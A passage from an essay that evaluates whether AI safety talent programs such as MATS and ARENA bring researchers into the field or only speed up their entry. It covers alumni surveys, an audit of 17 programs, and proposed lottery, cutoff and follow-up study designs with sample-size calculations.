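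Arb had no comparison group, and it acknowledges that people keen enough to join the camp might have published within a few years anyway. Removing experienced people also assumes that the camp did nothing for them. The same method applied to MATS would exclude Arthur Conmy and Engels. Still, Holton had expected that nearly everyone was already headed for AI safety, and he was surprised by how many people owed their positions to the camp. Lucius Bushnaq, who later helped lead interpretability research at Apollo, was one of those who called the camp pivotal.

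In a comment on Arb's report, Ryan Kidd explained why MATS puts acceleration ahead of conversion. Producing a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out, and much of what they need to learn is hard to write down, so they have to work alongside one of a few experienced mentors. MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants at the time, and many of those it rejected were very capable researchers or engineers who, Kidd wrote, could not find a better option. He thought that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city such as Berkeley and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

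Kidd, now MATS's chief executive, made a related argument in 2026. MATS picks the strongest applicants, who would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option, such as a full-time job at a good safety organization. This is a good reason to think that most fellows had no better offer when they accepted. It doesn't show how much worse their next option was, or whether a lab would have hired them six months later. The alternatives have also improved since Kidd's first comment, because Anthropic and OpenAI now run their own fellowships.

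Some people nearly choose a different career. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Neel Nanda recalls that he almost accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, then decided to spend a year on AI safety internships. A call with 80,000 Hours had earlier put him in touch with people in the field. After he joined Anthropic and had Chris Olah as a mentor, he writes, it was "pretty overdetermined" that he would stay. If his experience is typical, a little early help can change someone's career, whereas a fellowship for someone already committed mostly changes how soon they become useful.

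The exception is a fellow who is committed to AI safety but not to interpretability. MATS could lead such a person to choose interpretability while only speeding up their entry into AI safety, and none of the published surveys separates these two effects.

### What a year was worth in 2023

Acceleration was worth most when the teams were small. Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024) reported in *Open Roles in Mechanistic Interpretability* that Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 members that spring and had hired ten people during 2023. They estimated there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide.

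If nobody left and the other seven had all joined before 2023, the team averaged about 12 people that year. Someone who joined in January 2023 instead of January 2024 therefore added about a twelfth to the team's work that year, before allowing for the time a new employee needs to settle in. By 2025, when Nanda put the team at 25 or more people, an extra year of one person's work added at most 4%.

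This assumes that the team would otherwise have had one fewer person. If Anthropic would have filled the same post with someone 80% as productive, the gain was a fifth of a person-year, or less than 2% of the team's work in 2023. But the early recruits also helped choose the research agenda and train later hires, so their first year could have been worth more than this calculation gives.

The value of acceleration relative to conversion depends on how long research will continue to matter. One calculation in the discussion of Arb's assessment counted each year of research as worth 20% less than the year before, which makes ten years of work worth about 4.5 years of work done now. On that basis, bringing someone in a year early is worth about 22% as much as converting someone who then works for ten years. If research will matter only for the next three years, converting someone is worth about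 2.4 years of work done now, and a year's acceleration is worth 41% as much. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, within a few years, and someone who shares that expectation has good reason to value acceleration.

### The audit of 17 programs

The Effective Altruism Forum article that called Christopher Clay's dataset the largest in the field mainly audited 17 talent programs, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs and the Anthropic Fellows Program. The auditor is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has not attended any of the programs. None of the 17 had published outcomes for any comparison group, such as rejected applicants, similar people who never applied, or people not selected in a random draw. None had specified its measures of success before a cohort began. The programs already have most of what a comparison requires,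 because they score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details.

The auditor counts a placement as adding a researcher to the field only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. Surveys of alumni address the first condition, but almost nobody has studied the second. The closest example the auditor found was from 80,000 Hours, which described 15 cases in which it had recommended a candidate the employer wasn't otherwise considering.

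The auditor's most pointed evidence against MATS came from the program's own 2024 survey, in which 30% of alumni said they would have attended without a stipend. The auditor argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their own way into alignment research, and that MATS may therefore be measuring how well it selects people and presenting that as its effect on them. But people would also be willing to attend unpaid if they thought the program would help them a great deal. Some alumni who would have accepted less money also had savings or a job to return to, and MATS covered their housing and food. The 30% figure is better evidence that some fellows didn't need the stipend than that they didn't need the mentoring.

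One reader objected that the auditor's standard doesn't count the work a program saves employers by screening candidates. The auditor agreed that this was a benefit and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person.

Kidd replied that MATS's main goal was to get talented people into AI safety careers as quickly as possible, not to account for every hire. He thought many alumni would not otherwise have got their jobs, and pointed to the 2024 survey. Another commenter, who works in global health, thought the surveys were good but considered asking participants to be among the weakest forms of evidence. He proposed that MATS randomize admission among its best applicants for one round.

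Kidd objected that there are only a few years left before very advanced AI arrives, so even slightly worse fellows could do lasting harm by wasting the best mentors' time. The mentors also make the final choice, and because they are volunteers, MATS can't make them work with people they don't want. Finally, the outcomes that matter most, such as new organizations and important research, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

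But Kidd also gave reasons for running a trial. MATS might be choosing fellows badly and could perhaps fix this easily, and good evidence might persuade mentors to choose differently. He suggested that a panel of experts could judge fellows' work at the end of the program to get an answer sooner. The auditor pointed out that a study of past applicants would avoid most of Kidd's objections, since no mentor would have to accept anyone they hadn't chosen. Kidd's concern about urgency is a reasonable argument against randomizing a cohort, but it does not explain why no program has published a study of applicants it has already rejected.

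### A lottery among borderline applicants

In a lottery, mentors would admit the applicants they were sure they wanted, reject those they were sure they didn't, and fill the remaining places by drawing names from the rest. Eighteen months later, researchers would look up everyone in the draw and compare winners with losers, counting people by the result of the draw even if a winner had declined the place or a loser had got in later. Since only chance separated the groups, a clear difference would be the effect of being offered a place.

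In summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. It could have combined the waiting list with the 63 people it was least sure about admitting, and chosen 63 from the combined group by lottery.

The main threat to the result is that applicants who lose the lottery would still get similar training. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, and mentors ranked 15% of them as candidates for a place, compared with 6% of first-time applicants, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). Some losers would therefore get in on a later attempt, and others would go to a lab's fellowship, so the lottery would measure how much better MATS is than the next option. A donor deciding whether to renew a grant needs that comparison, but it would be a poor guide to the program's effect in 2022, when there were fewer alternatives.

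A lottery doesn't reduce the number of people admitted, but some applicants would lose a place they would otherwise have won. MATS could at least explain the rules in advance, and one commenter suggested giving applicants who lose the draw a certificate showing that they had qualified. The other drawback is that mentors might get someone they had ranked lower.

This second drawback may be small. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort, and the analyst concluded that fine distinctions within the top fifth were "largely guesswork". But the analysis could include only applicants good enough to be admitted, and it did not test mentors' judgement after interviews and trial tasks. Kidd could still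 be right that mentors choose better than a random draw would.

A lottery also doesn't measure a program's effect on the applicants everyone wanted to admit. Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, wrote that its courses exist mostly for the best three of about 15 participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. The auditor answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

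### People just above and below the line

A second design, called regression discontinuity, uses a program's past admissions decisions. Researchers rank applicants by score, find the admissions cutoff, and check whether later success jumps at that point. If 60% of those just above the cutoff have safety jobs after 18 months, compared with 45% of those just below it, the program probably raised the chances of people near the cutoff by about 15 percentage points.

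Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff works only if the two groups are nearly identical and nobody adjusted scores to admit a favorite. No one loses a place because of the study, so the main ethical concern is privacy. Applicants gave their information to get into a program, not to take part in research, and the auditor recommended that programs remove names and either ask for consent or document a legal basis for the study.

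MATS poses a practical problem because no single cutoff score decides who gets a place. *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* (2026) divided 575 finalists into ten groups by their general application score. Mentors ranked 30% of the third-lowest group, 2% of the fourth-lowest, 28% of the next and 38% of the highest. These figures don't support the analyst's claim that almost nobody succeeds below a certain score. MATS did use a cutoff earlier, to decide who reached the final stage, but people who barely passed it were still not much closer to a place. Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who got through in the ordinary way.

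The score is even less useful for interpretability. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* (2026) followed 23 of Nanda's trainees through the summer 2026 admissions. Mentors ranked five of the nine who had passed MATS's general screening and eight of the 14 who had failed it, almost the same rate. An evaluator would have to compare the last people to receive offers on each mentor's own list with the first who didn't. That would replace one large comparison with dozens of tiny ones, which researchers could then combine.

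### Following up rejected applicants

The simplest study would look up what happened to people who reached the final stage but did not get in, then compare them with fellows who had similar scores and experience. It could include many more people than a lottery. In summer 2026, mentors seriously considered 519 applicants, for example by inviting them to do a trial task or an interview. Public profiles would provide most of the outcomes. For the rest, the global health commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to fill in a survey.

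The study would be reliable only if the scores captured everything important the mentors noticed. They almost certainly don't, since a mentor may have chosen between two applicants with equal scores because one gave a good answer in an interview. The fellows would then be slightly stronger from the start, and the program would look better than it was. If rejected finalists did nearly as well as fellows without attending a similar program, MATS probably added little. A wide gap could come from the program, from the mentors' choice of stronger applicants, or from both.

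ARENA has apparently looked at whether attending made a difference for borderline applicants. Someone from the program said in a forum discussion that this unpublished analysis found it did, but added that the effect could come from the signal ARENA's name sends to employers. Such a signal would help a participant get hired without making them a better researcher, and if the employer had only one post to fill, another candidate would have lost out.

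The ethical concern is again mostly privacy, though some people may not welcome a message about an old rejection. Whichever design a program used, it would need to publish its definition of success before looking at the results. Otherwise it could choose the definition that made it look best. Ideally, the jobs would be classified by someone who doesn't know who attended.

### How many people a study would need

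All three designs share a problem, which is that very few people get interpretability jobs at labs. About 14% of Nanda's fellows had one by August 2025. If the true rate for his stream is 14%, and 7% would have got such a job without it, then the stream doubles a person's chances, which is a large effect.

The number of people a lottery needs in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

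p₁ is the rate without the program and p₂ is the rate with it. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 7% and 14%, the study needs 7.84 × (0.0651 + 0.1204) ÷ 0.0049, or about 297 people in each group.

Nanda would need 37 rounds of about eight fellows, or more than 18 years at one round every six months, even if he chose the eight at random from 16 good candidates each time. A single round would show almost nothing, because eight fellows would produce no lab hires 30% of the time if each had a 14% chance of being hired, and 56% of the time if each had a 7% chance.

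Broader outcomes are much easier to study:

| Outcome | Rate without the program | Rate with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability job at a frontier lab | 7% | 14% | About 300 |
| Any AI safety job | 60% | 75% | About 150 |
| Any AI safety job | 50% | 75% | About 55 |

A lottery with 63 people in each group could therefore detect an effect of 25 percentage points on all safety jobs, but would probably miss one of 15 points. A comparison around an admission cutoff would need more people than a lottery, because applicants far from the cutoff add little information. The auditor proposed combining several programs. This would make it easier to detect an effect on safety jobs in general, but would help much less with interpretability jobs, since most programs send so few people to the lab teams. It would also hide differences between programs, such as Nanda's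 stream and a four-week course.

A study could also measure publications, which are common and public. In the unsigned analysis, 56 of 73 fellows from the winter 2024–25 cohort had at least one. Researchers would have to exclude papers that fellows began during the program, as Arb did with camp projects, or the program would get credit just for assigning the work. They could then count only interpretability papers, which would at least bring the study closer to the lab teams' work.

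The auditor's second condition is whether the employer could have hired someone equally good. To check this, the auditor suggested asking hiring managers, at the time of each hire, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. Their answers would still be guesses, but managers, unlike fellows, have seen the other candidates. There are so few hires that a lab could ask about every one. Nanda could already answer these questions for Conmy and Engels.
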